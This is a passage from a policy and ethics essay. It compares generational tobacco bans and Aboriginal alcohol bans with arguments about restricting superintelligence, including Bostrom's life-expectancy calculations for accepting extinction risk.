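New Zealand's parliament passed the first national law of this kind in December 2022. It would have banned tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, cut the number of shops allowed to sell tobacco from 6,000 to 600, and removed about 95 percent of the nicotine from cigarettes. The New Zealand Government's *Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Amendment Bill* gives the starting dates of these measures as 2024, 2025 and 2027. A new coalition government used the bill to repeal all three on 28 February 2024, before any had taken effect, as part of its plan for its first hundred days. The cabinet had excused the bill from the usual analysis of its effects because it only repealed existing legislation.

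RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024) reports the debate over the repeal. Casey Costello, the associate health minister, called the law an untested form of prohibition and said vaping had already helped many people quit smoking. Chris Hipkins, the Labour leader, said repeal would kill people and accused the government of using tobacco revenue to pay for tax cuts.

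Smoking kept falling, and Xinhua's *New Zealand daily smoking rate falls below 6 pct for 1st time* (2026) reported that 5.9 percent of adults smoked daily in 2025/26, down from 9.4 percent five years earlier. Among those aged 15 to 17, only 0.3 percent did. These figures don't show whether the sales ban would have worked, because it would not have started until 2027. They also don't show that it was unnecessary, since the rate was still 13.9 percent among Māori and the government's goal had been less than 5 percent in every group by 2025. Daily vaping rose from 6.4 to 11.2 percent over the same five years. Legal tobacco sales fell by more than a fifth in 2025, but Costello acknowledged that black-market buying might explain part of the drop, according to Tobacco Reporter's *New Zealand Tobacco Sales Fall More Than 20%* (2026). Health Coalition Aotearoa's *Election 2026* (2026) reported that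 Labour promised in August 2026 to bring back the generational ban.

The Maldives was the first country to put a generational tobacco ban into force, on 1 November 2025. It applies to everyone born on or after 1 January 2007, including tourists. Atoll Times' *Maldives enforces tobacco ban for those born after 2007* (2025) reports that the ban covers smoking as well as buying and selling. The country also bans vapes for people of all ages, so young adults there cannot legally switch to vaping.

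In July 2026 the Maldivian parliament cut import duty on cigarettes, roughly halving the price of a pack for older smokers, less than two years after the government had doubled the duty. President Mohamed Muizzu denied that this was a retreat. Hameed (2026), in *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn*, quotes him as saying that the duty was cut because habitual smokers were turning to products that damaged their lungs even more. Other reports attributed the cut to smuggling. The tobacco ban for younger people remained in place, and a duty-free allowance for returning travellers in August excluded anyone born in 2007 or later.

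The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco, herbal cigarettes or cigarette papers to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, and other adults may not buy these products for them. It is not an offence for people born on or after that date to smoke. In England and Wales, a shopkeeper who breaks the rule faces a fixed penalty of £200 or prosecution. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026) points out that shop staff only have to check a birth date against one fixed day, which may make the rule easier to apply than the old one. Adults of any age can still buy vapes.

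In December 2026, ahead of the ban's start in January, the campaign group ASH cited a projection in *New year, new smokefree future* that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2 percent in 2023 to almost nothing by 2050. The policy is also projected to prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. The government says smoking kills about 80,000 people a year, so that is about two years of deaths at the present rate. The total is this low partly because smoking usually kills people late in life, and the oldest people covered by the ban won't turn 65 until 2074.

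The people restricted by the British law had no vote on it, because everyone old enough to vote in the 2024 general election was born too early for the ban to apply to them. Mill's complaint that democracy means government "of each by all the rest" fits this case unusually well, although the restricted generation will be able to vote for repeal as it grows up.

### Restricting buyers by punishing sellers

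The laws and proposals compare as follows.

| | Sellers | Users | Who can buy legally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal since 2001 (drugs) | Prison | A panel hearing, sometimes a fine | Nobody |
| Oregon, 2021 to 2024 (drugs) | Criminal penalties | $100 fine, rarely paid | Nobody |
| Maldives since 2025 (tobacco) | Fine | An offence if born from 2007 | Older adults |
| United Kingdom from 2027 (tobacco) | Fine or prosecution | No penalty | People born before 2009 |
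| Full ban on selling cigarettes | Penalties | No penalty | Nobody |

In Britain, only the shopkeeper is punished for an illegal cigarette sale, but the law still prevents a customer born in 2010 from buying cigarettes legally. Mill's objection to the Maine Law applies here too, because he was defending the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. Feinberg agreed that a person loses freedom when the law stops others from selling him what he wants. Gerald Dworkin called this impure paternalism, because the state restricts the seller as well as the buyer it is trying to protect.

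Some writers deny that a sales ban interferes with the buyer at all. Grill points out that if they are right, the ban isn't paternalistic toward the buyer. It isn't paternalistic toward the seller in any case, because it isn't imposed for his benefit.

Punishing only sellers still makes a practical difference. Police have no reason to search a teenager's pockets for cigarettes if having them is legal, but in the Maldives they may have a reason. Punishing sellers can also keep prices high, because dealers charge for the risk of prison. The economists Sónia Félix and Pedro Portugal found in 2017 that heroin and cocaine did not become cheaper in Portugal after 2001, as one would expect if dealers' risks had not changed.

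Mill also wrote in *On Liberty* that alcohol dealers have an interest in encouraging people to drink too much, and that this justified restrictions on the trade that would otherwise violate liberty. His argument applies strongly to tobacco companies, which make most of their money from addicted customers. But Mill had in mind licences and conditions of sale, and he rejected limits on the number of beer shops that were meant to make drink harder to get. He would probably have objected to New Zealand's cut in the number of shops selling tobacco from 6,000 to 600.

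### The case for banning cigarettes altogether

Mill's opponents usually argue that people make poor choices. The American philosopher Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that the state may often force competent adults to act in their own interest. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make predictable mistakes about how to get what they want. They give too much weight to the present, and they expect bad luck to happen to somebody else.
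2. Some of these mistakes cost them things they care about more, such as a long and healthy life.
3. Warnings often fail, because learning about a bias doesn't remove it.
4. Stopping someone from making such a mistake serves the person's own goals, so it doesn't impose anyone else's values.
5. The state may therefore use force if the conduct really does conflict with the person's long-term goals, the measure works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no cheaper measure would do as well.

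Conly thinks cigarettes meet these conditions. She counts the frustration of people who have to stop against a ban, so she isn't committed to banning every unhealthy pleasure. She also prefers open bans to nudges, which she regards as manipulative and often ineffective.

Grill and the philosopher Kristin Voigt reach a similar conclusion in *The case for banning cigarettes* (2016) but concede more to smokers. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average, and the losses fall most heavily on people already disadvantaged. Grill and Voigt accept that a ban on sales would override some people's considered choices and leave some of them worse off, but argue that the gains in well-being and equality outweigh this if the ban is effective.

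That condition is hard to meet. Bhutan banned tobacco sales in 2004 and lifted the ban in 2021, after years of smuggling from India. South Africa stopped cigarette sales for several months in 2020 during the pandemic. In an online survey by economists at the University of Cape Town, about 9 percent of smokers said they had quit, while more than 90 percent of the others said they had bought cigarettes anyway, at far higher prices. The respondents were not a random sample, and a planned ban that left vapes legal might do better than this sudden one. By Conly's conditions, though, a ban that mostly moves smokers to illegal sellers is unjustified.

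Bans are easier to justify on the grounds of addiction. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, says in *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) that cigarettes "take choice away". The head of Cancer Research UK says in the same press release that three-quarters of smokers wish they had never started. If smokers aren't choosing freely, a ban is soft paternalism, which even Feinberg could accept, and it doesn't need Conly's more controversial argument.

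This argument works best for people who already smoke, but the generational ban exempts them and restricts adults who have never smoked and so can't yet be addicted. Defenders can reply that most of those who start will regret it, and that starting is a little like Mill's contract of slavery, in which a free choice gives up later freedom. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024) adds that about 83 percent of smokers begin in their teens. But Britain already forbade sales to under-18s, so the new law mainly adds restrictions on adults. New Zealand's nicotine limit would have dealt with addiction more directly, since adults could still have smoked but would have found it easier to stop.

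Other objections concern Conly's claim that she accepts people's goals as they are. If three-quarters of Britain's 5.3 million smokers regret starting, about 1.3 million do not, or at least don't say so. Some may think the pleasure is worth a shorter life. Bill Glod, a libertarian writer, illustrates the usual paternalist reply with a heavy smoker who wants to live to see his grandchildren and would be better off if someone made him quit. The reply is convincing for this man, but a ban has to cover everyone who smokes. Conly's fourth step fails for people who have weighed the risk and accepted it, so supporters of a ban need Grill and Voigt's more candid argument that others gain more than these people lose.

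Glod also describes the worry that officials will abuse paternalist powers, perhaps with the support of criminals who profit from a ban. He gives the paternalist's reply that people abuse ordinary laws too, including traffic laws that police enforce to raise money, and that nobody abolishes those. The reply is fair, but it is less reassuring about possession laws, which let police search people for something they carry in private, than about rules that councils enforce in shops.

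The last objection, that the law treats adults unequally, applies only to generational bans. In 2040 a British man born in 2008 will be able to buy cigarettes, and his brother born in 2010 will not, although both will be about 30. A vapers' group made this complaint in New Zealand, according to Vaping Post's *New Zealand announces plans to scrap tobacco generational ban* (2023). An ordinary age limit treats people equally over their lives, because everyone waits until 18, but under a generational ban the younger brother can never buy cigarettes legally. A full ban would treat the brothers alike, but it would force millions of addicted people to stop at once or buy illegally. Sparing existing smokers seems a good enough reason for the inequality, though the younger man is no less competent to decide than his brother.

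### A claim to something nobody has built

Like the British tobacco law, most proposals to restrict advanced AI would bind the companies that make the product and leave users unpunished. If Mill and Feinberg are right, the public may still lose some freedom. One difference is that superintelligence, unlike cigarettes, has never been on sale.

A law can take away an option before a person wants it. Few ten-year-old girls in Britain want to smoke, but the new tobacco law will restrict those who would have wanted to at 30. A ban can also restrict people before the product exists. If a government had banned research into organ transplants in 1950, it would have restricted patients who needed a kidney in 1970, although hardly anyone in 1950 would have thought to ask for one. So the public seems to have a liberty interest in technology that nobody has built. That interest is limited, because it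 doesn't give anyone a right to the product. Would-be customers have a complaint only when the law stops a willing company from supplying them. If every AI company decided not to build superintelligence, they could be disappointed, but nobody would have restricted them.

The strength of that complaint depends on what they are missing. Someone with an incurable disease wants a treatment and may not care what kind of system finds it. If less powerful AI could find one, a ban on superintelligence would at most delay the treatment, and the patient would have a substitute, just as a British smoker who wants nicotine can still buy a vape. If only a superintelligence could find one, the patient could die because of the ban. Nobody knows which is true, so neither side can assume the answer that suits its case.

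The reason for the ban matters too. Mill objected to laws meant to stop people from getting a product. Critics of superintelligence mainly want to stop companies from building it, because they think building it endangers people who will never use it. The would-be user loses the product as a side effect, just as Grill's housemate gives up an occasional cigarette, and any safety she gains comes from restraining the builders, so the ban isn't paternalistic toward her. A law that kept adults from using AI companions because the users might become lonely or dependent would be much more like a tobacco ban, and the objections about addiction and differing values would apply to it almost unchanged.

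Conly's argument gives little support to banning superintelligence for its users' sake. She requires evidence that a product conflicts with its users' own goals. Doctors have studied smokers for more than seventy years, but nobody has experience with superintelligence, so supporters of a ban can't show that its users would regret it.

A law that binds only makers also depends on there being few of them. Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model and run or modify it on their own hardware. If a company published a dangerous system this way, everyone with a copy could become a supplier. To suppress it, a government would then have to make possession an offence and search private computers, which would bring back the problems of policing drug users.

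## Alcohol bans in Aboriginal communities

In 2007 the Australian government banned alcohol on Aboriginal land throughout the Northern Territory without asking the people who lived there. The young adults restricted by Britain's tobacco law can vote against it, and their number will grow every year, but Aboriginal people make up only about 3 percent of Australia's population and had little chance of voting the alcohol ban away. In the same few months, Aboriginal women in Fitzroy Crossing, a town in neighbouring Western Australia, asked for strict limits on alcohol in their valley and got them.

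### The emergency response of 2007

In June 2007 Rex Wild, a former public prosecutor, and Pat Anderson, a human rights advocate, published *Little Children are Sacred*, the report of their inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children in the Northern Territory. They named heavy drinking as one cause and traced it to poverty, unemployment and overcrowded housing. Their first recommendation was that governments consult Aboriginal people properly, and they wanted each community to have its own plan for alcohol.

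Within two months the federal parliament passed the Northern Territory National Emergency Response Act. The Act made it an offence to drink or possess alcohol in "prescribed areas", or to bring it in. These areas were mainly Aboriginal land and town camps, which are Aboriginal settlements in and around towns such as Alice Springs. *First Nations Australians' experiences of current alcohol policy in Central Australia* reports that they covered 42 percent of the Territory and estimates that the rules affected about 70 percent of its First Nations people. The government also took five-year leases over many Aboriginal townships and began income management, which reserved half of a person's welfare payments for approved spending such as food. Income management first applied in 73 communities, their outlying settlements and the town camps, according to *Evaluating New Income Management in the Northern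 Territory* (Bray, Gray and colleagues, 2012).

Australia's Racial Discrimination Act allows unequal treatment if it is a "special measure" to help a disadvantaged group. In 1985 a High Court judge, Gerard Brennan, wrote that the group's wishes were "perhaps essential" in deciding whether a law qualified. The government declared that its measures qualified, and also suspended the relevant part of the Act so that nobody could test the claim in court. Negrine (2025), in *Let Alone to Listen*, a legal study of the Territory's liquor laws, notes that the House of Representatives had 13 minutes to debate the suspension. He argues that the law used geography as a stand-in for race, because nearly everybody in the prescribed areas was Aboriginal.

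In 2013 the High Court took a less demanding view than Brennan's. It upheld the conviction of Joan Maloney for possessing spirits on Palm Island, an Aboriginal community in Queensland, and held that a state can create a special measure without consulting the people it restricts.

A Labor government took office in late 2007 and kept most of the emergency measures. A review board it appointed reported in 2008 that the measures had lacked "the positive, willing participation of the people" they were meant to help. To restore the Racial Discrimination Act, parliament extended income management to welfare recipients of every race in the Territory, but 90 percent of the people on it in December 2013 were Indigenous. The final evaluation, the Social Policy Research Centre's *Evaluation of New Income Management in the Northern Territory* (2014), found no clear community-level improvement and found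 that the scheme had made many people more dependent on welfare. Among Indigenous people on the compulsory version, 41 percent wanted to leave and 45 percent wanted to stay.

The Stronger Futures Act of 2012 continued the alcohol bans for another ten years. It raised the maximum fine for a first offence tenfold and added a possible six-month prison term. Communities could write their own alcohol management plans, but the federal minister had to approve them. By late 2015 ministers had approved one plan and rejected seven, according to *A historical overview of legislated alcohol policy in the Northern Territory*.

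### The lapse and return of the bans

The Stronger Futures bans expired in July 2022. *Stronger Futures in the Northern Territory Act*, a notice from NIAA, the federal agency for Indigenous affairs, described this as consistent with the government's commitment to self-determination, a people's collective claim to decide its own political and social affairs. The Territory government let each formerly dry community choose to stay dry, and 13 had done so by the end of January 2023. Many Aboriginal organisations objected. Priscilla Atkins, who ran the Territory's Aboriginal legal service, called the change "utterly irresponsible", and the Northern Land Council, which represents Aboriginal landowners, said that removing restrictions without proper consultation was as bad as imposing them without it.

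In February 2023 the Territory's parliament brought the bans back. A community can now leave the scheme if the director of liquor licensing approves its alcohol plan and at least 60 percent of its adults support the plan. The change affected few of the Territory's 96 major remote communities. National Indigenous Times' *NT Parliament votes to reintroduce alcohol bans across central Australia* reported that 88 would notice no difference, while SBS put the number affected at 12. The town camps also became dry again. NITV's *NT Government extends alcohol ban in town camps* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the government extended the bans there, which were due to end in early 2027.

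*Effects of Alcohol Policy on Alcohol related harm in Alice Springs* (2025), by the Aboriginal-run health service Central Australian Aboriginal Congress, gives the most detailed figures on the lapse. Congress found that after the bans expired, alcohol sales in the Alice Springs area rose by 15 percent and alcohol-related domestic violence assaults rose by 93 percent. After the restrictions of early 2023, sales fell by 26 percent, these assaults by 43 percent, and alcohol-related hospital emergency department visits by 25 percent. Because the fall in assaults started from a higher level, they were still about 10 percent more frequent than under the old bans. A further fall of 14 percent in 2025 brought them slightly below their level under those bans.

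These figures can't show how much the bans achieved. Three weeks before the bans returned, the Territory had limited takeaway sales in Alice Springs to one purchase per person per day, with none on Mondays or Tuesdays. Police figures from before and after November 2023 are not comparable because the police changed their recording system that month. There was no comparison town. According to an official review that Negrine cites, harm rose only from November 2022, four months after the bans lapsed. Congress used official data but was not neutral, because it had campaigned for restrictions. Since sales, police and hospital figures all fell, the two restrictions together probably reduced violence, but nobody has separated their effects.

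### Fitzroy Crossing

About 4,000 people, most of them Aboriginal, lived in the Fitzroy Valley in 2007. The valley had 55 funerals in a single year, 13 of them after suicides, and the hospital often treated 30 to 40 people a night for alcohol-related injuries. At the annual bush meeting that winter, June Oscar and Emily Carter of the Marninwarntikura Women's Resource Centre led a discussion of alcohol among women from the valley's four language groups, and the women agreed to act. On 19 July the centre asked Western Australia's director of liquor licensing to stop takeaway alcohol sales for twelve months.

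The meeting did not represent the whole valley, so the women also sought the support of elders, health workers and the police. The director agreed to a six-month trial from October and later extended it indefinitely. The valley's only takeaway outlet could sell nothing stronger than 2.7 percent beer, except to hotel guests. People could still buy and drink stronger alcohol at the town's two licensed premises. Four nearby communities then chose to ban alcohol entirely.

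*An evaluation of the effects of alcohol restrictions in Fitzroy Crossing* (Kinnane, Farringdon and colleagues, 2009), a University of Notre Dame Australia study, covers the first year of the restrictions. The amount of pure alcohol sold through the takeaway outlet fell by 91 percent, and alcohol-related emergency visits fell by 36 percent. But some people drove hundreds of kilometres to buy alcohol in other towns, and some left their children with grandparents while they drank. Dependent drinkers and their families paid more. A minority felt they were losing their rights as moderate drinkers "for the sake of a few".

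Reports of domestic violence to the police rose by 23 percent that year. The police and local services attributed the rise partly to people being more sober and less willing to tolerate violence. Police figures alone are therefore a poor guide to violence in Fitzroy Crossing or Alice Springs, because a rise may mean more assaults or more reporting.

Sun, Jian and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Alcohol Restriction on Hospital and Emergency Department Service Utilizations*, followed the town until 2013. Alcohol-related hospital admissions fell from 54.2 to 31.7 a year per 1,000 residents, and emergency visits from 534 to 295. The emergency figures are weaker evidence because they count all injuries, including those that didn't involve alcohol, and start less than two years before the restriction. The researchers could not find a similar town for comparison. By the sixth year, admissions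 had risen to 39 per 1,000, still 28 percent below the old rate. The size and timing of the drop suggest that the restriction helped.

### The same ban from a different author

Fitzroy Crossing restricted what one outlet could sell to Aboriginal and other customers alike, whereas the Northern Territory policy made it a crime to possess alcohol in areas where almost only Aboriginal people lived. The evaluations can't show that one policy worked better than the other, because they measured different things in different places. Since 1979 Territory law had let Aboriginal communities ask for dry status, and many had done so before 2007. In those places the emergency response imposed almost the same rule, so it took little alcohol away from anybody. It mainly gave the federal government what *A historical overview of legislated alcohol policy in the Northern Territory* calls a "veto" over the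 communities' own decisions.

The United States made the opposite change in 1953, when Congress let each tribe decide for itself whether to allow alcohol. Federal law had banned it in "Indian country" for more than a century. The Navajo Nation kept a ban, with a few exceptions such as casinos. Navajo drinkers were not much freer in 1954 than in 1952, but most people would say that letting the tribe decide was an improvement.

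The drinker's consent can't explain the improvement. A moderate drinker in Fitzroy Crossing who opposed the restriction had to give up takeaway wine because his neighbours thought the valley would be safer without it. Their agreement doesn't count as his, for the reasons Grill gives against the willing majority view. If the autonomy objection is only about what each person may drink, it is as strong in Fitzroy Crossing as in the Territory.

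Part of the remaining objection is that the 2007 ban was insulting. Turner's defence of general laws doesn't answer this, because the federal politicians who voted for the ban did not live in the areas it covered. Mal Brough, the minister responsible, spoke of "normalising" Aboriginal communities, and Negrine thinks such language implied that the people living there could not govern themselves. Women from the valley who said that alcohol was destroying their families were talking about their own relatives, so they could not easily convey the same contempt.

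Accountability also differs. Opponents in Fitzroy Crossing could argue with Oscar at public meetings, and she promised to attend any that were respectful. The government reviewed the trial after eight months and heard from residents. Under the 2007 law, a resident of a prescribed area had to persuade a minister in Canberra. But politeness and better access to the minister would not have fully answered the objection to that law. A woman who had never drunk alcohol and was glad to see it banned could still object that her community should have made the decision. The usual account of paternalism, which considers restrictions on one person, doesn't capture her objection because she isn't complaining about a restriction on herself.

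### Peoples as holders of rights

This objection has a basis in international law. The UN's two main human rights covenants, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966, begin with the same article, under which all peoples have the right of self-determination. Nearly all the other rights in the covenants belong to individuals rather than peoples.

Colonial powers had long justified their rule by claiming that it benefited the people they governed. The 1919 Covenant of the League of Nations placed some territories under the "tutelage" of advanced nations because their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves". This gave legal form to Mill's exception for "backward" societies. The UN General Assembly rejected this reasoning in 1960, when it adopted Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including Australia. The resolution declares that inadequate political, economic,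 social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

The resolution rejects readiness as a test for independence without claiming that every colony was ready. A country might accept this for two reasons. One is distrust of rulers, which Mill's exception also invites and the word "pretext" suggests. The other is that a people may govern itself even if somebody else would do it better, just as an adult may manage his own money badly. Only the second reason would still apply if a foreign ruler were honest and competent.

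Governments generally applied Resolution 1514 to overseas colonies and not to Indigenous peoples inside existing states, whose borders the resolution protects. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples partly filled that gap in September 2007, a month after Australia passed the emergency laws. It gives Indigenous peoples autonomy in their internal and local affairs, and asks states to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. Australia and three other countries voted against it, Australia partly because it objected to the right of self-determination. Australia endorsed the declaration in 2009, but it is not binding and the federal parliament has not made it law.

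Philosophers disagree about who is wronged when a government violates such a right. The British philosopher Peter Jones distinguished two conceptions in 1999. On the corporate conception, the group itself holds the right, much as a company can own a building that none of its shareholders owns. Through its laws, leaders and procedures, a people makes decisions that no member could make alone. A government that overrides those decisions wrongs the people, however its actions affect the members. On the collective conception, the members hold the right together, and only they can be wronged when it is violated, though none of them holds it alone.

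Individualists accept at most the second conception. They argue that a group has no experiences and can be better or worse off only through the lives of its members, so if nobody has a complaint, there has been no wrong. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz defended national self-determination in 1990 by appealing to the interests of members, whose dignity and prosperity depend on how their group fares. Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, attacked the comparison between states and persons in 1979, arguing that a state's claim to autonomy depends on whether its institutions are just to the people living under them.

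Suppose that every adult in a community privately wants a federal alcohol ban, but the council, following the community's law correctly, refuses one. On the corporate conception, a government that imposes the ban wrongs the community. On the individualist view it is hard to find a victim, and this seems right, because it would be odd to protect a group from something all its members want. But this does little to defend the 2007 law, because the woman who never drank can still complain that she and her neighbours lost their shared power to decide. The objection to the emergency response therefore requires only that people can have an interest in governing their affairs together, in addition to their interest in the result, and not that a group exists over and above its members.

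A community's interest in governing itself can be outweighed. If a community refused an outsider's ban that would save many lives, it would be extreme to think that self-government mattered more than all of those lives. Holding the benefit constant shows that a wrong remains when outsiders decide, but it doesn't show how large a benefit would justify that wrong.

### Members who wanted the bans

The comparison between a people and a person fails most seriously over violence inside the group, because it treats harm that members do to one another as the group's own business, like the damage a drinker does to his own liver. A woman whose husband beats her is a third party to his drinking, and belonging to the same community doesn't make his violence her choice. In Fitzroy Crossing, about four in five of those admitted to hospital after assaults were women. The Aboriginal Medical Services Alliance,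 which represents community-run clinics in the Territory, welcomed the 2026 extension for this reason. Its chief executive, Donna Ah Chee, a Bundjalung woman, said that the safety of women and children "must remain the overriding concern". A ban justified on this ground isn't paternalistic toward the victims, because it protects them from other people's violence.

The American philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 1999 that rights for cultural groups can give more power to the men who already dominate those groups, and that women, especially younger ones, must take part when groups negotiate with the state. An article of the UN declaration also requires states to protect Indigenous women and children from violence, "in conjunction with" Indigenous peoples. So the right of self-determination doesn't require a government to ignore the women, or allow it to claim their support without asking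 them. The government consulted neither the councils nor the women before the 2007 law, so it could not know which women wanted a ban or what kind they wanted.

The 2023 law is harder to judge. Aboriginal health and legal services had warned against letting the bans lapse, so the Territory could say it was responding to Aboriginal people, although it still made the decision itself. The rules for leaving the scheme give some protection to people who are afraid to speak. A community stays dry if more than 40 percent of its adults withhold support for a plan, which they can do without speaking up. The NT Government's *Liquor Amendment (Community Alcohol Plan) Regulations 2023* suggest that residents should be able to sign a plan in private. But the community must also submit a list of every adult with the signatures of those in favour, and a secret ballot would protect frightened residents better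 because anyone who sees the list can tell who did not sign.

Bans that Indigenous governments impose on their own communities can also wrong members. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Banishment, bans, property searches* (2026) describes several in Canada. The Esk'etemc First Nation in British Columbia banned alcohol in 1974, when its leaders thought almost everyone there was an alcoholic, and now claims a sobriety rate of roughly 95 percent. In September 2026 a legal advocacy group said it was representing two men from other First Nations who were challenging what they called warrantless searches and five-year banishments. One, a former chief in Ontario, lost his right to live in his home territory for public safety reasons while facing criminal charges that prosecutors later withdrew.

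The right of self-determination protects a First Nation's decisions from outsiders, but it doesn't make those decisions fair to the people who live under them. If a council's officers search a man's house without good reason, he has the same complaint against them as he would against police sent from Ottawa.

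## A risk of human extinction that people accept

Building an AI system that might kill everyone endangers other people, so Mill's harm principle does not protect it, even though the builders would die too. The opposing view treats humanity as a single person who risks only their own life, like a climber without a rope, because no outsiders would be harmed. A law against taking the risk would then be paternalism toward all of humanity. But the same reasoning would make a man's violence toward his wife the private business of their community, even though he is harming another person.

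### Belonging to the group and agreeing to the risk

Mill counts conduct that endangers other people as self-regarding only if they give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Someone who calls a risk to all of humanity self-regarding may mean that everyone in danger belongs to the group taking the risk, or that everyone in danger has agreed to it. Mill's definition requires agreement, which membership in the group doesn't imply.

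The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. In Häggström's story the driver asks first, and the family declines. If he jumped without asking, the risk would still fall only on the people in the taxi, including him. But he would wrong his passengers, even if the car landed safely, because they hadn't agreed.

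Most people are in the position of the passengers, because a few thousand people design and train the most capable AI systems and eight billion would bear the risk. Humanity is gambling with its own survival, but belonging to the same species as the developers doesn't make the risk self-inflicted for everyone else.

If everyone at risk had knowingly agreed, a ban meant to save them would be hard paternalism, and Feinberg would have rejected it. If seven billion people agreed and one billion refused, a law to protect the billion would not be paternalistic toward anyone, because it would restrain the seven billion for the sake of the others. Unborn people may also count as third parties, but that is a separate problem. People would be more likely to agree if the gamble were a good one for each of them, and one prominent philosopher has argued that it might be.

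### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to persuade people that advanced AI could end the human species. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he nevertheless argues that people alive today might do well to accept a large risk of extinction. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas people who decline to build superintelligence will still die of something, as about 170,000 people do every day. He compares humanity instead to a patient with advanced heart disease, who can refuse a bypass operation and expect to live several more months, or accept a much higher risk of dying on the operating table in return for many more years.

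His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching one. People alive now have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that served human interests would cure ageing, so that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, and 1 divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

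(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The threshold is much lower if the benefit is smaller. If people gained only 20 years, say because ageing proved incurable, the average would rise from 40 to 60 and the highest tolerable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. The threshold also depends on how much people care about distant years. In later models Bostrom discounts the future at 3 percent a year, values each extra year of a long life slightly less than the one before, and assumes that life after superintelligence would be better than life now. Applying his formulas to the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it gives the following thresholds.

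| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, every year counting equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, each extra year worth slightly less | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year, and twice as good | 72% |
| 60 years, every year counting equally | 33% |

The result depends most on discounting. Someone who cares 3 percent less about each successive year gives almost no weight to the year 3000, so later centuries add little to the benefit of a launch, while the next few decades, which the launch puts at risk, keep most of their value. The 97 percent figure therefore applies to someone who values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, and few people seem to live that way.

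Developers could also wait, and use the time to make the system safer. If *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, Bostrom's best waiting time in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Waiting pays as long as another year of research adds more to a person's chance of reaching the long life than a year of ordinary deaths takes away. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50 percent risk and that research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk every year. The best wait is just under nine years. By then the risk would still be about 32 percent, and about a fifth of the people alive today would have died. If research removed only a hundredth of the risk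 each year, the formula would recommend launching immediately at 50 percent, because waiting would gain too little. So slow progress on safety can be a reason to hurry, which is one of the stranger results of counting only average years of life.

Bostrom's more detailed models mostly favour reaching the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment while researchers test the real system. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges an act only by its effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. In practice, he counts the people alive today. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to online readers, he advised them not to fixate on the specific numbers and said that an overall judgement would have to take other factors into account. He also denies that his analysis by itself implies any particular policy.

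### One patient and eight billion

A heart patient can refuse surgery, and a surgeon who operated on her against her will would be guilty of assault even if the survival statistics favoured the operation. Bostrom's inequality shows that the average person would gain years from a launch, but it doesn't show that people consent to one. Treating the calculation as permission assumes that people agree to whatever raises their life expectancy, and many patients refuse operations that would raise theirs.

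The average also leaves out a conflict of interest, which Bostrom discusses. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. If the risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, his formula implies that someone who can expect to live five more years should want a launch today, while someone who can expect to live sixty should want to wait almost fifteen years, until the risk has fallen to about 23 percent. Neither would want the nine-year wait that suits the average person. By the time the younger person wanted to launch, the older one would have only about a one in twenty chance of being alive.

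Bostrom considers giving extra weight to the worst off, which he thinks would generally favour an earlier launch. That may be a fair way to settle a conflict of interest, but it overrules the young, who would have to accept a higher risk than is good for them. He adds that some old people would rather wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he expects younger people who want their parents to live to roughly balance them.

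Children can't agree to this risk, and about three in ten people alive are under 18. Parents consent to surgery for their children, so perhaps they could consent to this risk too. By Bostrom's simple calculation, a healthy ten-year-old with 70 years ahead of her should accept a risk of up to 95 percent. But parents may accept a dangerous operation for a child only when she needs it, and if she can safely wait, doctors prefer to leave the choice until she is old enough to make it herself. A healthy ten-year-old can wait, unlike her grandfather. But waiting for every child to grow up would never end, because more children would be born in the meantime.

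Everybody also has to undergo the same operation. When a heart patient dies in surgery, her family and the hospital carry on, and the surgeon may learn something that saves the next patient, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI that killed everyone. Bostrom allows in a footnote that his risk figure could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at the launch. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be as good as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years.

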